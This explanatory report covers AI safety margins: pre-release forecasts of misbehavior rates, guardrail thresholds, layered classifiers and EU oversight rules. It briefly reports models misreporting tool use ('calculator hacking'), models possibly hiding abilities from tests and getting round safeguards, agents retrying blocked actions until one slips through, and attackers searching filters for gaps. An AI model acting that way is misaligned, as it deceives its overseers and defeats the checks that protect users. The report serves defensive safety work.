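### Forecasts checked against real use

OpenAI has compared forecasts with how its models behaved after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real conversations with an older model, remove everything after a chosen user message, and have the new model write the next answer. They use an automated grader to count instances of 20 kinds of misbehavior, from hateful content to lying about tools. After release, they run the same grader on real conversations with the new model.

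Simulated deployments avoid much of the problem of unrepresentative test queries, and models are less likely to recognize them as tests. A detector classified at least 98.9% of runs in traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated deployments was much closer to the rate for real conversations.

The forecasts covered three releases, and most were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a rate changed at least 1.5-fold between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and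 real environments, and they have since fixed one likely cause.

Outside researchers can try the same method with public data. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used about 100,000 WildChat conversations to forecast misbehavior by five OpenAI models. The forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate 95% of the time. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most relevant to AI agents. A few extreme misses may account for much of that difference, but old chatbot conversations are a weak basis for forecasting what an agent will do with tools.

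### Turning past errors into a margin

A developer can set a safety margin directly from a record of past forecasts and outcomes. It divides each actual failure rate by its forecast, which shows how many times too low the forecast was. It then picks a multiplier large enough to cover a chosen share of these ratios. It multiplies the next model's forecast by that number before comparing the result with the target failure rate.

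The GPT-5.4 results are detailed enough to try this. The simulation underestimated the rate of misbehavior in 12 of the 20 categories. The table gives the multiplier, calculated from the published rates, that would have covered a given number of categories. The last column gives the same multiplier for a much simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 will misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 did.

| Categories covered | Multiplier for the simulation | Multiplier for the previous model's rate |
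|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 18 of 20 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 19 of 20 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 20 of 20 | 21 | 5.2 |

Suppose the simulation forecasts 2 failures per 100,000 answers and the target is 5. With a multiplier of 2.3, the adjusted forecast is 4.6 and the model meets the target. With a multiplier of 3.1, it is 6.2 and the model needs stronger safeguards. The developer should therefore choose the share to cover before it sees the forecast, for the same reason it should set the target first.

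The simpler forecast needs about the same multiplier as the simulation to cover most categories, and a much smaller one to cover them all. The simulation was more accurate for 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, so it is more useful for spotting a model that behaves differently from its predecessor. A cautious developer could apply the appropriate multiplier to each forecast and use the higher result.

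If the next error comes from the same distribution as the past 20, a multiplier just large enough to cover 19 of them has a 19 in 21 chance of covering the next one, which is about 90% rather than 95%. Reaching 95% requires covering the largest past error too, which raises the simulation's multiplier from 3.6 to 21. For 99%, the developer would need at least 99 past forecasts. The multiplier is estimated from the tail of a small sample, so it has the same weakness as a runway margin based on a few long overruns.

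Williams and colleagues estimate that their largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfectly realistic simulation. A developer should not cut its multiplier to 2.5 until the improved simulation has been used to forecast another release. The EU's Code of Practice refers to the historical accuracy of similar assessments, and correcting an old forecast does not provide that history.

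The calculation assumes that future errors will resemble past ones, which could be wrong in several ways. These 20 errors come from one model and one simulation, so a single flaw may have caused several of them. A new product could lead to queries unlike those in the old conversations. The record contains only models that the company released, and if low forecasts make release more likely, it will contain too many forecasts that were low by mistake. Because the same grader produced the forecasts and the real rates, any failure it cannot detect is missing from both.

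A multiplier also cannot raise a forecast of zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that some methods return exactly zero for the rarest events because they never find a query that triggers them. Williams and colleagues avoid this by adding half a failure to each count. With no failures in 100,000 answers, the forecast becomes about 0.5 per 100,000, and a multiplier of 3.1 raises it to about 1.6. The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3 per 100,000 for the same record, so the multiplied forecast would still be too low to serve as that bound.

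Parulekar and Liu also recommend choosing a method according to whether overestimates or underestimates would do more harm. In their tests on small models, a method that tended to overestimate did better when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily, and a less biased one often did better when both errors counted about equally. A method that tends to overestimate has a built-in safety margin, but it is hard to tell how large that margin is.

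These multipliers come from behaviors that occurred between about 2 and 320 times per 100,000 answers. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The record contains no forecasts of failures that rare, so we cannot check whether a multiplier of 3, or even 21, is large enough for them.

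## Choosing how strict a guardrail should be and how many to use

If a model's forecast failure rate is above the target, its developer can make the guardrails stricter or add more of them. Both changes usually stop more harmless requests, and extra guardrails also use more computing power. The developer therefore needs to know how many failures each change would prevent and how large these drawbacks would be.

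### The blocking threshold as a margin

Lowering a filter's blocking threshold is like lengthening a runway safety area. In a simple example, the suspicion scores of harmless and harmful requests each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, but harmless requests average 0 and harmful ones average 3. The false-block rate is the share of harmless scores above the threshold. The last two columns assume that one request in 100,000 is harmful.

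| Threshold | Miss rate | False-block rate | Harmful requests let through, per 100 million requests | Harmless requests blocked, per 100 million requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.13% | 500 | 135,000 |
| 2 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 159 | 2.3 million |
| 1 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 23 | 15.9 million |
| 0 | 0.13% | 50% | 1.3 | 50 million |

Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 cuts misses from 15.9% to 2.3% and raises false blocks from 2.3% to 15.9%. Lowering it again to 0 cuts misses to 0.13% but blocks half of all harmless requests. For every 100 million requests, that last step blocks about 21 more harmful ones and 34 million more harmless ones.

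Harmful requests are so rare that nearly every block is a mistake. Even at a threshold of 2, only about one blocked request in 2,700 is harmful.

A filter like this can meet a strict target only by blocking most harmless requests. The two illustrative targets set earlier allow a guardrail to miss one harmful request in 3,650 or one in 3.65 million. This filter would have to block 68% of harmless requests to meet the first and 98% to meet the second.

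### Weighing misses against false blocks

The general stopping rule applies here too: the developer should lower the threshold until the next step costs as much in false blocks as it saves in misses. Let h be the share of requests that are harmful, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false block. For the two curves in the example, the best threshold is:

threshold = 1.5 + (1 ÷ 3) × ln((1 − h) × F ÷ (h × M))

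If one request in 100,000 is harmful and a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a false block, the best threshold is about 3.03. At that threshold, the filter lets through 51% of harmful requests, because catching more would inconvenience too many people. A stricter threshold of 1 makes sense only if a miss does about 450,000 times as much harm as a false block. If a false block wastes 10 cents of a user's time, a miss would have to do about $45,000 of damage. Strict filtering is therefore easy to justify for help with a weapon but not for rude language.

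An error of a factor of ten in either cost moves the threshold by 0.77, which is a large move on this scale.

A better filter lowers both error rates. If the two averages were 5 apart instead of 3, the best threshold for the same costs would give a miss rate of 5.7% and a false-block rate of 0.03%. A developer that can't find an acceptable threshold should therefore look for a better filter.

Real scores may differ greatly from normal curves. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that look for jailbreaks in a language model's internal signals. One detector scored a random attack from a certain family higher than a random harmless prompt 94% of the time. If the scores had followed two normal curves with that separation, the detector would have caught about 73% of those attacks at a false-block rate of 5.4%, but it caught only 11%. At a false-block rate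 of 7.6%, it caught all of them, because the attacks' scores were bunched just below the first threshold. Before choosing a threshold, a developer should therefore plot the measured miss rate at each candidate threshold, separately for each kind of attack.

### A threshold with a guaranteed average error

Conformal risk control is a way to choose a threshold without assuming any particular curve. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start with a calibration set, a group of labeled cases that played no part in building the filter. Each case has a loss at each setting of the filter, with a maximum of B, and a stricter setting must never increase the loss. For n cases and a target α, the developer picks the loosest setting that satisfies:

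(n × average loss + B) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

When the goal is to control misses, the calibration set consists of harmful requests, and the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a block. The rule becomes (misses + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α. With 500 harmful requests and a target of 1%, the filter may miss at most four, since 5 ÷ 501 is just under 1%, whereas using misses ÷ n would allow five.

The extra 1 stands for the next request. The method requires that this request and the calibration cases be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The next request is then equally likely to be any of the n + 1 cases, so a setting that keeps the average loss over all of them at or below α also keeps the expected loss on the next request at or below α. The developer doesn't know the next request's loss and so assumes it is as large as possible, which can only make the setting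 stricter.

The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so a particular threshold can still fail to meet the target. In one test by Angelopoulos and colleagues, a program marked growths in medical images, with a target of missing at most 10% of the affected area. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, it missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. With that spread, nearly half of the splits would have exceeded 10%, although some of the variation came from the small test sets.

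The size of the calibration set also limits how strict the target can be. Even with no misses, the rule can't certify a rate below 1 ÷ (n + 1), where n is the number of harmful requests in the set, so a target of one in 3,650 requires at least 3,649 of them. The rule of three required about 11,000 because it gives 95% confidence in the particular system under test.

The original method can't cap the combined loss from misses and false blocks, because that loss falls and then rises as the filter gets stricter. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the guarantee to such losses if the procedure for choosing the filter's strictness is stable enough.

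In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to language models that screen email. They controlled false blocks instead of misses, which is easier because legitimate email is plentiful. They calibrated on 2,000 legitimate emails with a target false-block rate of 1%, and compared the results with those from thresholds chosen in the usual way on a validation set.

| Classifier | Usual threshold: false blocks | Usual threshold: detection | Conformal threshold: false blocks | Conformal threshold: detection |
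|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, a small model trained for this task | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

All three conformal thresholds met the target, but GPT-4o then missed almost half of the unwanted email, most of which was spam, not phishing. The two large models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, had used only 11 and 10 different scores, so their thresholds could move only in big steps. Averaging three answers from GPT-4o produced 105 different scores and raised detection to 73.2%, with false blocks at 0.5%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may give finer scores, which a developer can easily check by counting the distinct values.

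Bista and colleagues also tried smaller calibration sets. With 100 emails, BERT's false-block rate still averaged 0.6%, but its standard deviation was 0.6 percentage points, so some thresholds would have produced a rate above the target. They recommend using at least 1,000 emails.

### When real use differs from the calibration set

When the people or tasks change, exchangeability fails and the guarantee no longer holds. Tehabsim and colleagues used a tidy collection of written instructions to set thresholds that would block 5% of harmless prompts. At those thresholds, one detector blocked between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the language model it was protecting. Recalibrating on real prompts brought false blocks back to about 5%. But for one of the models, average detection across twelve kinds of attack fell from 96.5% to 57.0%, because the earlier figure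 had depended on blocking far more harmless use than the developer intended.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports a sharper failure in a guardrail for AI agents. Its threshold produced no false alarms in 192 calibration cases, which by the rule of three suggests a false-alarm rate below 1.6%. On new legitimate tasks, the guardrail flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of another's. Bad luck in the calibration sample can't plausibly explain such large gaps, so the new tasks must have differed from the calibration cases in ways that raised the false-alarm rate.

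The same thing happens when language models extract facts or answer questions. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) moved thresholds from one dataset to another in 16 cases where the model's ordinary error rate was above the target, and the error rate exceeded the target in 14. Kotte also gives a quick test of whether a target is realistic. If a model's ordinary error rate is e and the target is α, any threshold that meets the target must withhold at least (e − α) ÷ (1 − α) of the answers. A model that is wrong 24% of the time must withhold at least 15.6% of its answers to reach a 10% error rate, however good the scores are.

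A low average failure rate can also hide the failures that matter most. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that fill in the fields of a tool call, such as the text of an email or the account that receives a payment. Fields that determine where an action goes made up about 12% of all fields. If every failure fell in those fields, a 1% overall limit would allow about 8% of them to fail. In one test with a 10% overall limit, the overall failure rate was only 2.9%, but the guardrail let through every attack on those fields.

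They recommend a separate threshold for each type of field. This protects the dangerous fields but requires enough examples of each. Some of their calibration sets held at most 22 login credentials, but a 1% target requires at least 99. The separate thresholds also reduced the share of tasks agents completed, from 35.1% with no defense to 9.9% when the system only rejected suspicious calls and 25.2% when it could replace a suspicious value with a trusted one.

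Another option is to control the worst outcomes directly. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how to set a threshold that limits, for example, the average human-rated toxicity of the worst 5% of answers. This suits harms that vary in severity, but it needs human ratings of those answers.

### Adding more guardrails

A developer can stack several moderate guardrails instead of making one very strict. If the guardrails miss things independently, their miss rates multiply, so two that each miss 1% would together miss 0.01%.

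A common-cause failure is a single cause that defeats several safeguards at once. For example, two filters trained on the same examples may both fail on a language that those examples left out. Reliability engineers often describe this with a beta factor, β, the share of each safeguard's misses that come from a cause shared by all of them. For k guardrails that each miss a share p:

joint miss rate = β × p + ((1 − β) × p)^k

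| Guardrails, each missing 1% | No shared causes | A tenth of misses shared | Half of misses shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.50% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.10% | 0.50% |

If two guardrails each miss 1% of cases and a tenth of those misses share a cause, both will miss about 0.11% of cases, eleven times the rate if their misses were independent. A third guardrail barely helps, because almost all the remaining misses come from the shared cause. The joint miss rate cannot fall below β × p, where β is the fraction of misses that share a cause and p is each guardrail's miss rate. After the second guardrail, the developer therefore gains more by removing shared causes than by adding guardrails.

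Each added guardrail also brings more false blocks, though. At a billion requests a day with one in 100,000 harmful, a single guardrail lets through 100 harmful requests a day. A second reduces that to about 11, and a third to 10. If each guardrail refuses a different 0.05% of harmless requests, each adds 500,000 refusals a day. The second guardrail then refuses about 5,600 harmless requests for every miss it prevents, and the third about 620,000.

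Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the joint miss rate of two safeguards in terms of the correlation ρ between their misses:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two guardrails each miss 1% of cases and their misses have a correlation of 0.1, which analysts in many fields would call weak, both miss 0.109% of cases. Adding the second guardrail then reduces misses about ninefold, compared with a hundredfold if the misses were independent. At a correlation of 1, ten safeguards protect no better than one, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out about AI safety techniques.

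### How much AI safeguards overlap

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often safeguards missed the same dangerous actions, using 560 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database. The safeguards included language models acting as judges and a set of 174 fixed rules that matched text patterns. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same 1.1% of actions, but they missed the same 5.2%, or 29 actions, which was about half of each judge's misses. Adding a third judge from the same company reduced the number that all the judges missed to 26.

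The rules worked much better as a second layer. They missed 13.4% of the actions on their own, more than either judge, but the rules and one judge together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. This is probably because rules and language models fail in different ways, while language models tend to fail on the same cases. The sample was too small for Yang to establish that the rules' and judges' errors were independent, and the rules had been tuned on some of the same cases. On a set of cloud-computing actions that the rules weren't designed for, they missed 52.9%. A layer with that miss rate still lets through about half of what its partner misses, even if their errors are unrelated.

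A safeguard's accuracy when used alone is a poor guide to what it adds to other safeguards. Yang found that extra rules reduced the rule set's own misses by a fifth but caught nothing that had got past any group of three judges. A safeguard's miss rate also depends on whether referrals to a human reviewer count as catches. One judge that often referred actions missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if referrals counted and 9.8% if they didn't, so the lower figure wouldn't apply to a company with no reviewers.

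Research by Nogueira and colleagues, described in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), also found that programs written by different AI models failed the same tests far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability by less than half as much as expected.

Stacking safeguards can also block more harmless use than separate tests suggest. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around a small open model. From each safeguard's individual results, they predicted that the full stack would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%. Developers should test the full stack on both harmful and harmless cases before deciding whether to add another layer.

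### The measured cost of a deployed classifier

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for the classifiers that guard its Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to computing costs. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compare four later systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They paid outside testers to look for jailbreaks and counted a vulnerability as high-risk if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

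| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then an expensive one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then an expensive classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

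The last system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the second. Its first stage is a probe, a very simple classifier that reads signals the language model has already computed. The probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the more compute-intensive classifier, and the system then combines their scores.

This arrangement is a cascade, and its errors combine differently from those of a stack in which any layer can block. A harmful exchange that the probe misses never reaches the second classifier, so misses add up across the stages. The first stage therefore needs a low miss rate. The extra false alarms this causes are acceptable because each one only uses some computing time and doesn't by itself cause a refusal. In the earlier example with two normal curves, making a false alarm 1,000 times less harmful would lower the best threshold by 2.3.

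Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. This fits the result for rules and judges, since the probe works by a different mechanism from the classifiers.

The savings in computing are clear, but the improvement in security is less certain. Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the first system and one in 198,000 on the last. If the last system were as easy to break as the first, testers would find 3.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The questions and the payments to testers also changed between systems.

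No system was best on every measure. The last one refuses more traffic than the two before it, and at a billion requests a day, the gap between 0.036% and 0.050% is 140,000 more refusals daily. Some refusals are presumably correct, so the false-block rate is somewhat lower than the table's figures. *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of guardrails, treats the choice as a use-dependent balance of detection, false blocks, delay and cost. An agent that acts hundreds of times per task needs a fast check, while a company that reviews old conversations overnight can use a slow one.

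### Adversaries who look for the gap

The runway calculation assumes that the margin doesn't affect how far aircraft roll. Attackers who want a harmful answer, however, change their requests until one gets past the filter. Moving the threshold changes what they send, so a curve fitted to last year's requests doesn't describe what will happen at the new setting.

Repeated attempts can get past even a filter with a very low miss rate. If a filter misses one attempt in 10,000 at random, someone who makes 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. That person can then reuse and share the request that worked, and the filter may miss close to 100% of the copies. Cutting the miss rate to one in 100,000 makes the search about ten times longer, but it may not reduce the harm tenfold once someone has succeeded.

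Calculations of how much protection layered safeguards give are also less reliable against attackers. A joint miss rate measured on ordinary requests shows how often all the safeguards happen to miss the same request, but an attacker searches for requests that they will all miss. Yang therefore warns that the low joint miss rate for rules and judges gives no assurance against someone trying to defeat both.

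The miss rate also depends on the attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that one safeguard reduced an automated attacker's success rate from 74% to 3%. A different attacker succeeded 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search effort. A developer that knew only the first result would have underestimated the safeguard's failure rate against the second attacker by a factor of six.

For these cases, the effort needed to find a gap measures the margin better than a miss rate does. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last of the Anthropic systems and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. A developer can also limit an attacker's attempts. If it suspends an account after ten blocked requests, the attacker facing a miss rate of one in 10,000 has about a 0.1% chance of success per account and needs a new account after each suspension.

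The statistical method still works for much of what guardrails do, because many failures involve no adversary, such as when an agent deletes the wrong folder or a chatbot gives the wrong dose. Many people who ask for something harmful also give up after one or two tries.

A developer can therefore estimate the misses from each group separately and add them. Suppose that 9,900 of 10,000 harmful requests a day are ordinary and 100 come from determined attackers. If the guardrail misses 1% of the ordinary requests and 50% of the attackers' requests, it lets through 99 + 50 = 149 a day. If a stricter threshold cuts ordinary misses tenfold but the attackers adapt fully, the total falls to about 60, and 50 of those come from the attackers, the group that incident statistics describe worst.

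Sorting failures into these groups will get harder as agents do more of the work. When a guardrail blocks an agent, the agent may try other ways to finish its task until one gets through. The agent is then searching for gaps in the guardrail, even though its user may have no harmful purpose. The developer should count each series of attempts as one trial and measure how often a series ends in a guardrail failure.

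## Writing the margin into a deployment decision and revising it

After choosing its safeguards, a developer has to record how large a safety margin it left and what would make it reconsider. The Code of Practice calls for a written record of both for the most advanced models on the EU market.

### What the EU Code requires

Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, in the text of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the provider defines measurable tiers of model capability for each systemic risk, such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control. At least one tier must lie above anything the model has reached. The provider then decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for changes in the sources of risk, errors in assessment (including the record of past errors), and the possibility that someone circumvents, switches off or subverts the safeguards.

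Measure 7.2 normally requires the provider of a model to report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, by the time the model goes on the market. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable, and include details of the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. The AI Office generally receives the report without redactions, but the public gets at most a summary, so outsiders may never learn how large a margin was.

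The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin or how to calculate it. It requires only that the margin be "appropriate for the systemic risk", and it lets a provider express its risk estimate as a word such as "moderate". A single number for risks as different as nerve agents and election manipulation would have been arbitrary. But two providers with the same test results can choose very different margins, much as banks with similar losses could arrive at very different capital figures under Basel II.

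A provider could still put numbers on all three allowances. Suppose an AI agent that issues refunds may make at most one unauthorized payment per 100,000 tasks, and the provider forecasts a rate of 0.1 per 100,000 from tests. It multiplies the forecast by 3 for errors in the assessment, by 1.5 for changes before the next assessment, and by 2 for safeguards that weaken. The combined factor of 9 raises the forecast to 0.9, so the agent narrowly passes. A forecast of 0.12 would rise to 1.08, and the agent would fail.

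Only the first multiplier can come from a record of past forecasts and outcomes, and the other two are guesses until the provider has tracked several releases. Multiplying all three is cautious if the problems they cover are unrelated, because those problems would rarely all reach full size at once. But they may well be related, since a more capable model could both hide its abilities in tests and get around its safeguards.

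### Enforcement so far

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It can demand documents, test models itself and order a provider to reduce a risk. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% figure therefore applies to any provider with turnover above €500 million.

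A company that does not sign the Code must show by other means that it complies with the AI Act, according to the European Commission. A provider that ignored Measure 4.1 would therefore have to persuade the AI Office that its own approach was good enough.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) dates them to August 29, but the earlier date must be closer, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had already reported the requests on August 26.

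Accounts also differ on who had to answer questions about safety. Borak describes requests to more than 30 companies about safety, security and training. Mondaq describes one set of questions on safety, which covered outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and another on training data and copyright, which went to more than 30 companies. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions, so the number of companies questioned closely about safety is probably well below 30. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), the Commission was still reviewing the replies in October, and the requests did not imply that any company had broken the rules.

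At a July 2026 meeting with the Code's signatories, the AI Office said that clauses allowing a company to go ahead because a competitor has released something unsafe should apply only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). That would limit the drifting baseline these marginal-risk clauses can produce, though "exceptional" could be interpreted broadly.

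### How developers state their margins

OpenAI credits METR with first proposing the kind of policy that several developers now follow. Under METR's template, in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a developer specifies which capabilities it could not yet handle safely, what protections it needs, how it will catch early warning signs, how it will respond, and how others can hold it to the policy. The margin belongs in the plan for catching warning signs, because a warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond.

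Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set a numerical safety margin. It called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The tests were meant to give warning while the model was still a factor of six short of the dangerous level. If a model passed one test and grew fourfold before the next, a factor of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 would remain to cover mistakes. An outsider could check this buffer, but Anthropic sized it to fit the testing schedule rather than basing it on a record of how wrong earlier tests had been.

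By the end of 2025, the policy referred to capabilities "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, cites version 3.3, in effect since May 26, 2026, as the current policy. Mehta says that in the rewrite that began with version 3.0 in February, Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports replaced earlier commitments to pause. Any margin for a particular model is therefore more likely to be described in a Risk Report than set as a fixed multiple.

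In the current version (3.1) of Google DeepMind's framework, the size of the safety buffer depends on where the company sets its alert threshold. If a model reaches that threshold but Google judges that it is still far from the critical capability level and the risk is acceptable, the response may include "updating the alert threshold to ensure the safety buffer remains appropriate". Moving the threshold can be reasonable, because models often get top scores on easy tests long before they become dangerous. But the framework sets no minimum distance between the threshold and the critical capability level, so an outsider cannot tell whether a revision preserved the margin.

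Version 3.1 also added tracked capability levels. A later update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes them as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. They give Google an earlier point at which to assess a model and apply safeguards. In an outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk (2026) considers the levels an improvement but finds that the framework still depends on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

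Google comes closest to using incident statistics. When it decides whether its safeguards are adequate, it may consider the "historical incidence and severity of related events", among other factors. If data suggest that people often try to misuse models at a given level, the safeguards have to be stronger, and if attempts are rare, they can be weaker. The frequency of attempts is the incident rate in the basic identity, and using it this way moves the margin in the right direction, but Google gives no formula for how far the margin should move.

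OpenAI's 2026 governance framework calls for "appropriate safety margins" without specifying their size. It rightly treats the result of a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. OpenAI could estimate how far the true ability might exceed that bound by recording how much its older models' scores rose in the months after release.

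None of these published margins comes from incident statistics. Often the immediate obstacle is that a test no longer gives a clear answer. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, notes that Google's assessment of that model could not rule out that it had reached various thresholds. A developer that cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold also cannot measure how far the model is from it.

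### A proposal modeled on bank capital

Mehta proposes a system in which riskier AI deployments would require larger buffers, as riskier loans require banks to hold more capital. The buffers are restrictions, testing and audits instead of money. The proposal covers models that developers use inside their own companies, which are often more capable than released ones and face less regulation. It has three measures:

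- Effective compute-at-risk multiplies a model's training compute by its autonomy and its reach. The last two run from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry.
- Cumulative red-team hours add up the time testers spend attacking the model. Each hour counts for less if the testers depend on the developer or have limited access.
- The alignment robustness score, also from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar conditions.

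In Mehta's worked example, a hypothetical Model X works as a research agent for about 400 people inside a company. Its code also goes into production systems, so its effects extend beyond those users.

| Measure | Model X | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-at-risk | 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 = 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Top tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵ | Strictest tier |
| Red-team hours | 360 + 196 + 32 = 588 | At least 1,000 | Too little testing |
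| Robustness score | 0.62 | At least 0.75 | Too unstable |

The first row uses the upper ends of the estimated ranges for autonomy and reach. The middle estimates, 0.70 and 0.15, would give 3.15 × 10²⁵ and keep Model X out of the top tier. The range for autonomy is wide because the company disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so withholding information puts the model in a stricter tier. Responding to incomplete disclosure with a stricter tier is the most useful idea in the proposal, and a regulator could apply it to any kind of margin.

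In the second row, testers actually spent 1,680 hours. The company's own team spent 1,200 of them, which Mehta weights at 0.3 for independence. Outside contractors spent 400, weighted at 0.7 each for independence and access. A government institute spent 80, weighted at 1 for independence and 0.4 for access. Because Model X failed all three checks, it loses permission to write to production systems until an independent audit, and the company may not give it more users or tools.

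Mehta calls the access weights "illustrative placeholders" and says the same of the thresholds. The result depends heavily on these values. If the independence weight for the company's own team were 0.65 instead of 0.3, the total would be 1,008 hours and Model X would pass the second check without further testing.

The autonomy and reach scales create a different problem because they are relative to the rest of the industry. If a competitor built an agent twice as autonomous, Model X's autonomy score would halve, its compute-at-risk would fall to 3.2 × 10²⁵, and the model would leave the top tier, although it would be as dangerous as before. Mehta considers this adjustment appropriate for supervising a whole industry, and it may help a regulator decide which companies to watch most closely. But it does not suit a margin that has to keep one model away from a fixed level of harm.

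None of the three measures counts incidents. Red-team hours could help estimate a failure rate if the record also included what the testers found. By the rule of three, 1,000 hours without a serious finding would suggest that testers of similar skill need more than about 330 hours on average to find one. Mehta acknowledges the objection that the ratios and tiers could give false assurance, and wants pilot exercises to calibrate them before anyone relies on them.

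### How a capability margin wears away

Mehta would also tighten the buffers when capabilities across the industry advance quickly, because a margin that is adequate today may be gone in months. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that the time horizon of models on METR's mostly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

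If a developer states its margin as a multiple of the current time horizon, then:

time until the margin is gone = doubling time × log₂(margin)

Suppose a developer's best model can handle 25-hour tasks, and the developer has decided that a model capable of 100-hour tasks would need much stronger safeguards. The margin is fourfold, or two doublings. If the task length doubles every 3.6 months, the margin lasts 7.2 months. The last column shows a slower pace for comparison.

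| Margin | Lasts, if doubling takes 3.6 months | Lasts, if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 2.1 months | 4.1 months |
| 2-fold | 3.6 months | 7 months |
| 4-fold | 7.2 months | 14 months |
| 6-fold | 9.3 months | 18 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 23 months |

The margin also has to last until the developer can act on the next test. Let T be the time between assessments, R the time needed to install stronger safeguards, d the doubling time and E the factor by which a test might underrate the model. The smallest adequate margin is:

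margin = E × 2^((T + R) ÷ d)

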